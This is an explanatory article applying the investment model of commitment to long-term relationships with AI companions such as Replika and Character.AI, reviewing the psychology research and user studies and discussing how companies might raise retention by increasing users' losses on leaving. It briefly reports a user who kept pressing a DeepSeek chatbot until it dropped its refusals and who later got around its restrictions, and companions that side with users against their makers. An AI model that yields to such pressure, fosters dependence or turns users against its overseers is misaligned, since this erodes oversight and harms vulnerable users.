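# Commitment and Engineered Dependence in Long-Term Relationships with AI Companions

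## AI companions and the psychology of staying

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a person uses for an ongoing social relationship, as a friend, romantic partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Some products are made mainly for this. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka opened to the public in 2017, gives each user one companion with a name, an animated body and a relationship label the user chooses. On Character.AI, which launched in 2022, users write and publish characters and talk to those written by others. Talkie, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, and Chai, from a Californian start-up, work similarly. Companies sell general chatbots such as ChatGPT as assistants, but some people come to treat one as a friend, boyfriend or wife.

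How many people have relationships with AI companions depends a good deal on what counts as a relationship. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). Of these teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, but only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships of any kind. Character.AI has since closed open-ended chat to under-18s.

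For general chatbots, the shares are much smaller, though the totals are much larger. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming et al., 2025) sorted a sample of messages by topic and put 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role play. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week at the time, so 1.9% comes to roughly 340 million a week. Many of those will be requests for advice about a human partner, so the number is a poor count of companion chats, but it suggests that even a rare use of a general chatbot can involve many people.

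The companies usually earn money from a mix of subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Replika's subscription unlocks romantic relationship modes and voice calls. Character.AI sells a monthly plan for about ten dollars and shows advertisements, and Talkie adds a virtual currency. Under any of these arrangements, a company earns more from users who stay longer. If the same fraction of subscribers cancels every month, the average subscription length in months is one divided by that fraction. At ten dollars a month, a cancellation rate of 20% gives an average of five months and $50 per subscriber. Halving the rate to 10% doubles those averages to ten months and $100, without the company having to attract more subscribers.

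Companies' incentives depend on their business model. Advertising revenue grows with the time users spend, while a flat subscription brings in the same amount each month however much they talk. Since every reply costs the company money to compute, its ideal subscriber might be someone who never cancels and doesn't talk very much. But both models reward keeping users, which a company can do by making the relationship better or by making it harder to leave. Cancellation rates alone can't show which it has done. Telling the two apart requires a theory of why people stay in relationships, and social psychologists have had a fairly good one since about 1980.

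### Two standards for judging a relationship

Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga (2011), in *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes*, trace the model to a car journey. In the summer of 1976 Caryl Rusbult, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, was driving back from Los Angeles when her traveling companion asked her why people stick with their partners. She spent most of Arizona and New Mexico describing the research on attraction, which covered factors such as similar attitudes and physical appearance. At the Texas border the companion, a little sheepishly, asked the question again. The research explained why people like each other but much less about why they stay together, and it had trouble explaining why some unhappy couples stay together and some happy ones part.

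Interdependence theory already contained most of the parts for a better answer. John Thibaut, who taught Rusbult, and Harold Kelley had laid it out in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). The theory holds that people judge what they get from a relationship, rewards minus costs, against two standards.

The comparison level is what a person has come to expect from relationships in general. *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations* (Rusbult, 1980) attributes it to past experience and to seeing how similar people are doing. People are satisfied when they get more than they expect and dissatisfied when they get less, even if an outsider would call the relationship a good one. Someone who has had a string of bad relationships may therefore be content with very little.

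The other standard, the comparison level for alternatives, is the value of the best thing the person could have instead, whether that is a different partner or being alone. It affects whether they leave. If a relationship falls short of what someone expects but is still better than the alternatives, they will be dissatisfied and stay. Thibaut and Kelley called such relationships nonvoluntary. A contented person can also leave because something better has turned up.

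The 1959 theory already distinguishes satisfaction from staying. According to the theory, return visits to a companion app show that it is better than the user's alternatives, but not that it is good. This matters because "our users keep coming back" is a natural defense of such a product.

### The investment model

Rusbult thought two standards were too few to explain why people stay. She argued that people also stay because of what they have already put into a relationship, and this addition gave the investment model its name. Most relationships survive a bad month or one partner meeting someone attractive, but they would end at that point if staying depended only on how the relationship compared with the alternatives.

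Investment size is how much a person has put into a relationship that would be lost, or lose value, if the relationship ended. Rusbult separates two forms. Intrinsic investments go directly into the relationship, such as time, emotional effort, money and secrets. Extrinsic investments start out separate and become tied to the relationship later, such as a home that someone believes they would have to give up along with the partner. Neither form can be moved to the next relationship, so a person loses more by leaving as their investments grow.

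The model's outcome is commitment: the intention to stay in a relationship, with a long-term outlook and a felt bond to it. Rusbult (1983), in *A Longitudinal Test of the Investment Model*, writes the theory as two short equations:

satisfaction = (rewards − costs) − comparison level

commitment = satisfaction − quality of alternatives + investment size

Quality of alternatives is how well a person thinks other people, other products or solitude would meet their needs. It works like satisfaction, but the person rates the best available option outside the relationship. Each term is supposed to be a weighted sum. The value a person gets from a partner's sense of humor, for example, is multiplied by how much they care about humor, and each resource invested is weighted the same way.

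An example with invented numbers shows how someone unhappy can stay. Dana has talked to the same AI companion every evening for two years. Her rewards are worth 5, mostly from having someone to talk to at night. Her costs are worth 4 and include the subscription, lost sleep, and replies that have become repetitive. She expects a net 3 from relationships in general, so her satisfaction is (5 − 4) − 3 = −2.

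She also has a better option. Two old friends would happily see more of her, and she estimates that this would bring her a net 3. Measured against the same expectation, the alternative scores 3 − 3 = 0. If nothing else mattered, her commitment would be −2 − 0 = −2. This example assumes that she leaves if her commitment is below zero, so she would leave. The model itself has no fixed threshold, and in the model staying only becomes more likely as commitment rises.

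But over two years Dana has told the companion things she has told nobody else, and its memory of her can't be read by any other app. She rates what she would lose by leaving at 4. Her commitment is then −2 − 0 + 4 = 2, so she stays even though she is dissatisfied and has a better alternative.

Suppose the company wants to raise Dana's commitment from 2 to 4. It could improve the companion until her rewards reach 7, which would raise her satisfaction from −2 to 0. Or it could leave the companion as it is and increase what she would lose by leaving from 4 to 6. Either change would reach the target, but only the first would benefit Dana. Much of the argument about AI companions is over which of these a given design is doing.

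Raising the comparison level doesn't change commitment in this arithmetic. If Dana's expectations rise from 3 to 4, her satisfaction falls to −3, but her alternative also falls, to −1, so her commitment is still −3 + 1 + 4 = 2. The expectation cancels out, as Rusbult notes in comparing the two options. On this model, teaching people to expect more from relationships would make them less happy with a disappointing one but wouldn't, by itself, get them to leave.

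### The first tests

Rusbult couldn't ethically assign people to good or bad relationships, so in her 1980 experiment 171 students read a story and imagined themselves as its main character. In the women's version, Sarah is dating Robert, who has just moved away, and John would like to take her out. Depending on the version, Robert had moved either 60 or 1,000 miles away, and John was either moderately attractive or moderately unattractive. Sarah had been with Robert for one month, for a year, or for a year while also working for his father, in a job she would feel she had to quit if she started seeing John.

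Commitment rose when John was less appealing, when the couple had been together longer, and when Sarah's job was at stake. Having the job at stake made participants more committed to Robert even though it did not make him a better boyfriend. Distance, the cost of the relationship, lowered satisfaction but had no reliable effect on commitment. The effects on commitment were moderate. On a scale from 3 to 27, average commitment rose from about 15 in the version with the least to keep Sarah in place to nearly 20 in the version with the most.

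A survey of 111 students about their own relationships had similar results. Satisfaction alone correlated with commitment at .65, and adding alternatives and investments raised the correlation to .78.

For the 1983 study, Rusbult followed 34 students who had been dating someone for at most eight weeks. They filled in a questionnaire every 17 days for seven months, during which ten of the relationships ended. Satisfaction rose with rewards. Costs had almost no effect overall, though they began to lower satisfaction in the later months. Commitment rose with satisfaction and investments and fell as alternatives improved.

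The model accounted for 89% of the variation in commitment, but this overstates how well the three factors explain it. Rusbult's analysis gave every participant a separate term, which captures whatever is stable about that person. In a second analysis, she used only the direction in which each person was moving over the seven months, and the three factors explained 78% of the variation. Alternatives (−.46) and investments (.40) both carried more weight than satisfaction (.24). The sample of 34 people is too small to rely heavily on that ordering, but it is weak evidence that *growing* commitment may owe less to growing happiness than a single snapshot would suggest.

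Only four people in the study had partners who left them. Their costs had risen and their rewards had grown less than those of the people who stayed together, yet they kept investing at the same pace and their alternatives kept getting worse, a pattern Rusbult called entrapment.

### The Investment Model Scale

For years researchers measured all this with improvised questions. *The Investment Model Scale* (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, 1998) introduced a standard questionnaire, and most later work uses it or a shortened form. People rate their agreement with 22 main items from 0 to 8. Five items measure satisfaction ("Our relationship makes me very happy"), five measure quality of alternatives ("My alternatives are attractive to me"), five measure investment size ("I have put a great deal into our relationship that I would lose" if it ended) and seven measure commitment ("I want our relationship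 to last forever"). People first answer some concrete items, about shared memories or secrets told, which are meant to get them thinking about what an abstract word like "investment" refers to.

In three student samples of 415, 313 and 186 people, the items measuring each factor were consistent with one another, with reliability between .82 and .95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Satisfaction, alternatives and investments together explained between 69% and 77% of the variation in commitment. Satisfaction was the strongest predictor in all three samples. In the largest, investment size did not reliably improve the prediction once satisfaction and alternatives were included.

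About fifteen weeks later, the researchers telephoned 137 people from the third sample. Thirty-six of the relationships had ended. Commitment alone explained 23% of the variation in who had broken up, and adding the other three measures didn't significantly improve the prediction. This fits the idea that satisfaction, alternatives and investments influence whether people stay by changing how committed they are.

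Six of the 36 said that their partner had ended it. Their average satisfaction had been 5.9, close to the 5.6 of people who left and well below the 7.0 of people who stayed together. Their commitment had been 7.0, slightly above the 6.8 of people who stayed together. They also had the poorest alternatives of any group. These results repeat the 1983 pattern, though in only six people.

Rusbult and colleagues also checked whether personality explained commitment and found that it mostly didn't. Of 104 correlations between the model's variables and traits such as self-esteem or the need for other people's company, only two were larger than .25. Longer relationships had slightly more commitment and investment, but no reliable difference in satisfaction or alternatives. If these findings carried over to AI companions, asking what kind of person gets stuck on an app would be less useful than asking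 what the app offers its users, what else they have, and what they would lose by leaving.

### How well the model predicts

The individual studies are small, and most of the participants are American undergraduates, so the pooled results deserve more weight. Le and Agnew (2003), in *Commitment and its theorized determinants*, combined 52 studies, covering 60 separate samples and 11,582 participants. Rusbult and colleagues report that commitment correlated at .68 with satisfaction, −.48 with quality of alternatives and .46 with investment size. The three overlap, because satisfied people tend to invest more and to think less of their alternatives. When this overlap is taken out, satisfaction had a weight of .51, investments .24 and alternatives −.22. Together the three explained 61% of the variation in commitment.

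*Commitment in relationships* (Tran, Judge and Kashima, 2019) updated the 2003 review with studies up to early 2016, covering 202 samples and 50,427 people. Satisfaction correlated with commitment at .65, investments at .53 and alternatives at −.43. These correlations are roughly the same size as in 2003, except that investments, which had been about as strong a predictor as alternatives, were now stronger. Satisfaction was the strongest predictor in both reviews, which suggests that most committed people like the relationship they are in and don't stay mainly because they are trapped.

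Predicting what people do is harder. Twelve of the studies that Le and Agnew pooled, with 1,720 participants, recorded whether people later stayed or left. Commitment correlated with that outcome at .47, which accounts for about 22% of the variation, almost the same as in the telephone follow-up. Rusbult and colleagues summarize a later review of breakups before marriage that covered 137 studies and nearly 38,000 people. Commitment was again a strong predictor. People whose relationships ended had scored about 0.8 standard deviations lower on it, which is a good result for a psychological questionnaire.

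The gap between 61% and 22% is still informative. The 61% figure measures how closely one set of a person's answers relates to another, usually given in the same sitting, while the 22% figure measures how well the answers predict what happens later. The questionnaire doesn't capture much of what makes people leave, so anyone studying whether an app retains people would do well to count departures as well as ask about intentions.

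Two later additions improve the predictions somewhat. Goodfriend and Agnew, whose work the 2011 chapter describes, found that plans for the future predict commitment beyond what past investments predict. This could explain how people who have known each other for only a few weeks can be very committed, since leaving would mean losing the future they had planned. Etcheverry and Agnew found that people's beliefs about what their friends and family think of the relationship also improve the predictions.

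The same chapter also lists studies in which the three factors help to predict commitment to things other than a person, including a job, a bank, a brand, a sport, a course of medical treatment and even a foreign policy. It is therefore reasonable in principle to apply the model to software, but whether it fits AI companions needs to be tested on their users.

### Wanting to stay, and having to

The investment model uses two terms, alternatives and investments, to cover everything that holds a person in a relationship. Other theorists divide these factors differently, in ways that are useful for understanding AI companions.

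George Levinger, a psychologist who wrote about the breakdown of marriages, distinguished the attractions that draw people into a relationship from the barriers that keep them from leaving, such as religious rules against divorce and legal costs. Barriers have little effect on people who are happy in a relationship, but they hinder those who try to leave. Rusbult regarded Levinger's barriers as close to her own idea of investments, and the two often overlap, since a shared house is both. But a barrier to exit is anything that makes leaving expensive or difficult without making the relationship better, whether or not the person has put anything into it. A cancellation page that takes twenty minutes to find is therefore a barrier but not an investment.

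Barriers to leaving do seem to keep people in relationships. Lawrence Kurdek followed couples for five years and found that these barriers predicted which couples stayed together (reviewed in Beals, Impett and Peplau, 2002).

The sociologist Michael Johnson distinguished three kinds of commitment by how people experience them. People may stay because they want to (personal commitment), because they feel they ought to (moral commitment), or because they feel they have to (structural commitment). Structural commitment covers poor alternatives, pressure from other people, investments they can't recover, and the effort of ending the relationship. Rusbult's equations have no separate term for moral commitment, and it is easy to overlook when the partner is a program. But someone who believes their companion would suffer if they left, or who has promised it never to leave, is staying at least partly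 out of duty. Reminding a user of that promise appeals to a motive that doesn't depend on how good the relationship is.

Rusbult and Martz (1995), in *Remaining in an Abusive Relationship*, tested these ideas using records of intake interviews at a women's shelter. They examined how women's circumstances affected whether they returned to violent partners, which people had commonly explained by something wrong with the women. Women were more committed to their partners if they had poorer economic alternatives or had invested more in the relationship, for example by marrying. More committed women were more likely to go back. Satisfaction was only weakly linked to returning, or not linked at all, depending on how the researchers measured it. A woman with no income, nowhere else to live and ten years of marriage behind her may go back because leaving is too hard in her circumstances.

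Later work supports the main idea but complicates it. Rhatigan and Axsom (2006), in *Using the Investment Model to Understand Battered Women's Commitment to Abusive Relationships*, found that each of the three factors contributed separately to commitment, so less satisfied women were less committed even in abusive relationships. *College Women's Stay/Leave Decisions in Abusive Dating Relationships* followed 323 students over a ten-week term and could predict which abused women would leave, using an expanded version of the model that included childhood abuse, psychological distress, self-esteem and avoidant coping. Personal history therefore matters alongside the three factors.

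The shelter study matters here because it shows how far commitment can diverge from satisfaction, and that ordinary facts about money and options explain the gap. It doesn't make an AI companion comparable to a violent husband. It also shows a problem with commitment as a measure, since a high score could belong to someone who is very happy or someone who can't get out. Dependence means relying on a relationship for needs that a person cannot, or believes they cannot, meet elsewhere. *Running on empty* provides a questionnaire for nonvoluntary dependence, which is roughly the condition of staying because one has to. Across three studies, scores on it were related to commitment, investments and alternatives but had no significant relation to satisfaction. The questionnaire is therefore closer to the right instrument than commitment alone for finding out whether a product is holding on to unhappy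 users.

Commitment is also easy to confuse with attachment, habit and addiction, which can each lead someone to open the same app every night. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person turns to someone for comfort and is distressed by separation, and it can outlast any intention to stay. Habit is behavior that a familiar cue triggers with little thought, such as reaching for the phone on getting into bed, and it doesn't require thinking about the future. Addiction is a loss of control in which a person continues despite harm and often despite wanting to stop, so an addicted user may intend to leave.

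### Where the theory is weak

Most of the evidence is correlational. People with few alternatives are more committed, which could mean that poor alternatives produce commitment, or that committed people stop looking. There is good reason to suspect that the second explains some of the correlation. Rusbult and colleagues describe a line of research on how committed people protect a relationship, which includes disparaging attractive alternatives, forgiving more, and seeing their partner in an unrealistically good light. So commitment also affects satisfaction and alternatives, which are supposed to cause it. If a companion user says that human company has nothing to offer them, that belief could be a cause or a result of their commitment, and a researcher can't tell which from a single survey.

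Experiments have found effects in the predicted direction. Besides the one using the story about Sarah and Robert, there are two on support for the American "war on terror" in which Agnew and colleagues varied all three factors at once and found the predicted pattern. In all of these, though, participants were reacting to a description, and nobody has been able to randomly assign people to invest two years in a partner.

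Self-report is the other persistent problem. The same person answers the questions about satisfaction, investments and commitment, and some of those questions are nearly identical. "I feel very attached to our relationship" counts toward commitment, while "I feel very involved in our relationship" counts toward investment size. In the three samples for the 1998 scale, commitment and satisfaction correlated at between .75 and .84, high enough to raise doubts about how separate they are. In the 1980 role-play experiment the correlation was only .24. *The measurement and prediction of commitment in dating relationships* addressed this problem in a study of 232 dating couples, using a strict definition of commitment that excluded content belonging to its predictors. Self-report and overlapping questions probably inflate the 61% from the pooled studies somewhat.

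Parts of the theory have also had little testing or have done badly in tests. Costs should lower satisfaction, and therefore commitment, but in Rusbult's own studies they hardly affected commitment. She suggested that romantic ideals stop people from admitting that costs matter, since costs did matter in her research on friendships and jobs. That is a reasonable guess, though she also allowed that the measurement might have been poor or the model wrong. Rusbult left the comparison level out of her questionnaires because she thought people can't separate what they get from what they expect, so her studies didn't test the full satisfaction equation.

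One item on the standard commitment questionnaire asks how likely the person is to date someone else within a year, and treats a high likelihood as a sign of lower commitment. The blog Sex and Psychology argues that this item presumes monogamy and that the scale should cover sex more fully. The monogamy objection is stronger for AI companions, because a user may well have a human partner too and see no conflict. However, *Cross‐Cultural Validation of Commitment Measures* (2026) found the scale valid and reliable among both 189 Iranians and 240 Canadians.

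The theory was also developed around couples whose relationships no outsider controlled. In it, alternatives and investments are circumstances that build up or happen to people, and nobody else gets paid when the couple stays together. With a companion app, one company produces the partner's messages, stores the shared memories, decides whether users can take those memories with them when they leave, and designs the cancellation page.

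## Does commitment theory fit a partner that is a product?

Applying the investment model to AI companions assumes four things about their users:

1. They get rewards from the companion, which they weigh against its costs and their own expectations.
2. They put things into the relationship that they would lose by ending it.
3. They compare the companion with what they could have instead.
4. Together, these judgments predict whether they stay.

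There is plenty of evidence that users find companions rewarding, and reasonable evidence that they invest in them. It is less clear how users weigh the alternatives, and hardly anyone has tested whether rewards, investment or alternatives predict which users stay with their companions.

### Weddings and pregnancies on Replika

Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick made the most direct attempt to interpret these relationships through the investment model, in *Love, marriage, pregnancy* (2025). According to Petrova's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI* (2025), they recruited 29 people aged 16 to 72, mostly men, from online communities of Replika users. All had a romantic relationship with their Replika. The participants answered open-ended questions in an online survey, and the researchers sorted the answers into recurring themes.

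Most participants described an emotional connection, and many called it love. The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* quotes several who thought of their companion as a husband or wife. A 66-year-old man, whose Replika was pregnant in their role play, said he couldn't live happily without her. A 36-year-old woman was pregnant in her role play and edited pictures of herself and her Replika together. The researchers interpreted the weddings and pregnancies as investments, which would make the relationship harder to leave as people put more time, emotion and imagination into it.

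Participants also talked about satisfaction and alternatives, often explaining their commitment by needs that other people weren't meeting. A 37-year-old woman said her Replika made her feel valued and wanted, which her exes hadn't. Others found it safer to tell a chatbot about past trauma or suicidal thoughts because they didn't expect it to judge them. They also recognized that it couldn't help with practical matters, sometimes gave generic replies, and had no body.

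Replika's developers removed erotic role play in February 2023 and later restored it. Nearly all participants said the change had distressed them. Many blamed the developers and saw their Replika as a fellow victim, and some became more devoted to it. One participant realized during the ban how strong their feelings were, changed the relationship label to "married", and role-played a wedding and honeymoon.

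That wedding doesn't fit the researchers' reading very well. If investments produce commitment, the devotion should follow the wedding, but here it came first. Investment and commitment probably each produce the other, and written answers from a single survey can't show which effect matters more.

The study establishes that some people are committed to a companion in ways that resemble a marriage. It can't show how common such people are, because the participants were volunteers from forums for Replika enthusiasts. People who got bored with the romantic mode had little reason to be there, so the sample leans heavily toward those who stayed. Without people who left, or any scores to compare, the researchers couldn't test whether investments kept anyone in a relationship when satisfaction alone would not have. They also couldn't ask follow-up questions.

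### Rewards at a low price

The evidence on rewards goes beyond Replika. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Some used dedicated apps and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The interviews lasted about an hour, and 12 participants also annotated screenshots of important moments in their chats.

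Their relationships tended to go through four stages. They began with an unmet need, such as loneliness or exam stress, or with a wish to explore a fantasy. They deepened because the companion was always available and asked for very little. Many then broke down because an update or a memory failure interrupted them, or because the companion came to seem inadequate. Afterwards, some people went back, while others kept using the companion as something less than a partner.

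Most participants thought the relationship had been good for them. One man used his companion to calm down from autistic meltdowns between therapy sessions. A woman said she had become much better at taking her medication. Another man stopped both his medication and his therapy, and counted this as a benefit. The investment model measures rewards as the user sees them, so stopping treatment adds to his satisfaction whether or not a doctor would consider it a benefit.

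This also means we can apply the model without settling a larger argument. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) describes a dispute over relationships with chatbots, which some people think can be as meaningful as human ones and critics call a dangerous distraction. Whichever side is right, users might still stay because they like the companion.

It is harder to say what users compare these rewards with. They might judge a companion by what they expect from software, rather than from relationships in general, and be delighted that it seems to care at all. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study judged her Replika by a human standard and ended the relationship, partly because they couldn't do things together. A man who used Grok treated his companion as "the perfect model" and found people disappointing by comparison. Rusbult's questionnaires don't measure expectations,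 so they wouldn't show which standard someone was using.

A relationship with an AI companion also has unusually few costs for the user. Bayor, Weinert and colleagues (2025), in *Social-Oriented Communication with AI Companions*, point out that the exchange of benefits and costs may work differently with a non-human partner. One of the young men Chen and Hiniker interviewed said he did most of the talking and didn't really ask how his companion felt. Others were relieved to be able to complain without burdening their friends. With so few costs to subtract, even modest rewards can leave a user satisfied.

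This may matter less than it seems, because costs had little effect on commitment in Rusbult's studies of couples. And companion users do incur costs, many of them outside the conversation. One woman skipped classes to keep chatting, which a questionnaire about the burdens of the relationship itself could easily miss. A man with many artist friends who opposed AI lied to them about using it, and hated doing so. Other costs appeared only later. One participant stopped telling his companion about arguments with his mother because it kept losing the context and he had to explain everything again.

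### Putting a lot into something easy

AI companions are a puzzle for the model because they demand almost no effort. Effort is one of the main things people invest in a human relationship, so users of a companion should have little to lose by leaving.

But many users put in a great deal that the product doesn't require. Pan, Fortunati and Edwards found in *Grooming an ideal chatbot by training the algorithm* that members of an online Replika community devoted considerable thought and feeling to training their chatbots. A 20-year-old woman in Chen and Hiniker's study told her companion she was pregnant, so that the child could keep him company when she returned to the real world. They then role-played prenatal checkups and shopping for baby clothes. If she left, she would lose that imagined future, much as people who leave a human partner lose the plans they made together.

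Researchers haven't measured these losses well. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to a conversational AI and turned what they heard into survey questions. After trying these on 673 Chinese users, they kept 20 questions covering four dimensions:

- emotional realism, the belief that the connection is genuine
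- separation anxiety, or distress at losing contact with the AI
- emotional investment, the tendency to confide in it and share things with it
- romantic intimacy

"Emotional investment" and Rusbult's "investment size" have similar names but measure different things. Someone could confide in a chatbot every night without feeling that they would lose anything by stopping. They would score high on emotional investment and low on investment size.

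The questionnaire is still useful for measuring the bond. On a scale from 1 to 5, scores averaged 2.2 among people who saw their AI as a tool or assistant and 4.2 among those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. Among emotionally involved users, scores correlated at .44 with the share of their interactions that were emotional but at only .27 with daily time spent, so usage figures alone are a poor guide to how attached someone is. Higher scorers also said more often that the AI made their lives better (.53), which is a reason not to treat a strong bond as harmful in itself. But Chen and colleagues dropped every reverse-worded question from the final version, so people who tend to agree with whatever a survey asks will appear more bonded than they are.

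The best objection to the idea that investments keep users with a companion is that a new one might soon do just as well. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, came close to testing this. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.AI about their companions. Of these users, 110 then chatted once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which was given little more instruction than to be a companion, listen and keep its answers short. It could draw on earlier sessions. After each chat, participants rated the new bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion.

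In the first week, people rated the new companion much as they rated their own on many measures, apparently because they carried their expectations over. The gap between the ratings widened in the second week and then narrowed. By the fourth week, 13 of the 22 ratings didn't reliably differ, including those for engagement and attachment. Hwang and colleagues concluded that, within about a month, users can develop the kind of relationship with a new companion that they have with their own.

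Two of the remaining differences suggest that some parts of a relationship take longer to replace. The new bot still scored about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point measure of how intense and irreplaceable the relationship felt. Participants also expected to be less upset about losing access to it, by about 0.6 points. The investment model would predict this if a new chatbot can quickly supply good conversation but not a shared history.

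The study didn't measure investment size, however, so this explanation is only a guess. Only 84 people completed the fourth week, and if those who liked the bot least had dropped out, that would explain some of the narrowing. The study also followed people's first month with a new chatbot rather than how their existing relationships developed. Having to start again may not deter some users much. Of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed, 10 were willing to retrain their AI from scratch if it became unavailable.

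### Alternatives without exclusivity

In most romantic relationships, taking another partner means giving up the current one or deceiving them. People with an AI companion don't face that choice. Some of the Replika users in the 2025 study were married, and a 54-year-old man said his Replika filled a gap that his wife no longer filled. He has both, so for him his wife isn't an alternative to the companion.

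Two studies of related relationships suggest that this makes alternatives matter less. *Motivational determinants of continuance usage intention for generative AI* (2025) applied the investment model to 446 American ChatGPT users. Satisfaction and investment size predicted commitment to ChatGPT, and commitment predicted the intention to keep using it, but quality of alternatives had no significant effect. Most people use ChatGPT as a tool, so this result may not apply to someone who is in love with it.

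Television characters are in some ways a better comparison. *Committed to Oprah, Homer, or House* (Branch, Wilson and Agnew, 2013) adapted the Investment Model Scale to students' relationships with their favorite characters and TV personalities, who didn't know the students existed. Students answered separate questions about three alternatives: following other characters, spending time with friends, and following no characters at all. Satisfaction and investments predicted commitment in both samples (259 and 196 students). Of the three alternatives, only following no characters predicted commitment.

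Branch and colleagues had expected this. A viewer can have several favorites and watch them with friends, so the relationship ends only if the viewer gives up characters altogether. The same may be true of AI companions. Enjoying time with friends might not make a user less committed to a chatbot, but being happy without any AI companion might. A single question about "alternatives" would combine the appeal of seeing friends with the appeal of having no companion.

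The lack of a physical meeting probably doesn't explain why alternatives matter less. *Antecedents of the Attitudes Toward Singlehood Among Young Adults* describes a survey of 205 Americans about potential partners they had met only online, in which better alternatives were associated with lower commitment. These respondents were looking for a human partner, and choosing one person usually means turning down others.

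The model also explained less in the television study than it does for couples. The three factors and viewing habits together accounted for 38% of the variation in commitment in the first sample, compared with 61% in the studies pooled in 2003.

### Staying without meaning to

No published study appears to have given the Investment Model Scale to users of AI companions, though some researchers have studied their commitment in other ways. Chang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Human-AI Companion Dynamics*, modeled how closeness to a companion chatbot affects commitment and the willingness to continue. *I love you my AI companion do you* surveyed 527 users of companion apps and treated commitment as one component of love, alongside intimacy and passion. Neither shows how much these users' commitment depends on satisfaction, investments and alternatives, or whether that commitment predicts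 who leaves.

Seven of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had broken up with a companion, and five later went back. Some of the departures fit the model well. One man lost interest when his exams ended and he no longer needed the comfort. A woman who had turned to Character.AI after a breakup deleted it about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Several of those who returned said they were lonely, as the model would also predict.

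Other users stayed without wanting to. A 21-year-old woman called her relationship an addiction and said she was trying to break away from it. The man who lied to his artist friends said he couldn't stop. Both might score low on a good commitment questionnaire while the company still counted them as loyal users. Such cases are the most serious objection to using the model to predict who stays. Habit or loss of control may better explain why these people stay, though 16 interviews can't show how many of them there are.

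### A partner that can't leave

A companion can produce the sentence "I'll never leave you", but it doesn't decide whether the relationship continues. Either the user or the company can end it. Whether or not the companion has a mind, it has no other partner to go to and can't leave because the user has treated it badly.

This is compatible with the investment model's equations, which contain only one person's judgments. The television study suggests that someone can be committed to a partner who offers nothing back. *Beyond the Transaction* examined a case in between, relationships between performers on camming sites and the members who pay them. Members reported greater satisfaction and investment than performers, but the two groups didn't reliably differ in commitment. Payment therefore doesn't rule out commitment on either side, but unlike an AI companion, a performer can decide to quit.

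The one-sidedness matters more for how the partners interact. In most human couples, both people have something to lose, so each has a reason to accommodate the other. AI companion users have less need to compromise and don't have to worry about a rival.

Companions sometimes turn people down. An 18-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker that she had declared her love to a DeepSeek chatbot for three or four days while it gently refused, with lines such as "You should love someone in the real world." She found this painful but kept insisting until it said yes. She thought the refusals came from restrictions meant to stop users from forming romantic relationships, and she later found ways around them.

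### The company as a third party

A relationship with an AI companion has three parties: the user, the companion and the company. The user feels affection for a character, but the company decides how that character behaves. In a human couple, the person someone loves also decides how to treat them.

This separation lets people resent the company while staying committed to the companion. The Replika users who blamed the developers did this, and Chen and Hiniker found that most of their participants also distinguished the company from the companion. But the distinction isn't always clear to users. After a safety update, one woman's companion on Claude began rejecting intimate conversation, and she accused it of breaking its promise to love her forever. It replied that it couldn't promise to stay the same because "they" could change its parameters at any time.

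The company's own model wrote that reply, in which the companion sided with the woman against the company. One of the Replika users similarly said that her companion had complained about the ban on erotic role play. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company planned this. It could still benefit a company, because users who are angry about an update and might otherwise cancel have a reason to stay and keep paying if they think the companion is suffering from it too.

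Under the investment model, a company could also use its control to make a companion worse without losing users who have invested enough in it. Dana, the invented user from the earlier example, had a satisfaction of −2, alternatives worth 0 and investments worth 4, which gave her a commitment of 2. Suppose the company switches to a cheaper AI model and her rewards fall from 5 to 4. Her satisfaction drops to −3 and her commitment to 1, so she still stays. A human partner could take advantage of her investments in the same way, but would usually lose more if she left than the company, which would lose ten dollars a month.

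Users seem to notice the imbalance. In *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026) analyzed 1,131 online posts and surveyed 610 people. They found that the company's control over the companion increased users' sense of unequal power, which was associated with greater vulnerability and lower well-being. The companion's warmth and availability had the opposite effect, producing what they call a "positive" dependence. A companion can comfort users while leaving them exposed to company decisions they have no part in.

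Users have some power as a group. Replika's developers restored erotic role play after a widespread outcry, although one user's threat to leave would hardly have worried them.

Having a third party also makes it less clear what a user is committed to. Someone might love the character, like the app and distrust the company, and their answer to a survey question about "your AI companion" could refer to any of the three. The distinction matters in practice when a user wants to leave the company but keep the companion, because their success depends on how much of the relationship they can take with them.

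## Investment size: what users put in and cannot take out

Users who want to keep their companion but leave the company that runs it have to work out which parts of the relationship they can move. They have usually put several kinds of things into the relationship and would lose each in a different way.

Time differs from the other investments because users can't get it back by staying. If they leave, they lose what that time produced, such as a companion that can follow a story about their sister without being told who she is. Much of that depends on accumulated memory, the record of past chats that the software draws on when it writes a reply. A user who loses the account also loses this record unless they have a copy. A tuned personality is harder to copy because it comes partly from instructions and corrections, which a user can write down, and partly from the underlying AI model, which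 stays with the company.

When users leave a companion they have confided in, they lose a listener who already knows their background, and they can't take back the secrets they shared. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) quotes a user who cleared a chat, archived it and turned off the companion's unprompted messages, but still got a notification from it most days.

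Rituals such as nightly conversations and anniversaries end when the relationship does, though some leave objects behind. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, describes members who wear physical rings to mark an engagement or marriage to a companion. Users cannot resell the subscriptions, outfits or extra messages they buy, or use them in another app.

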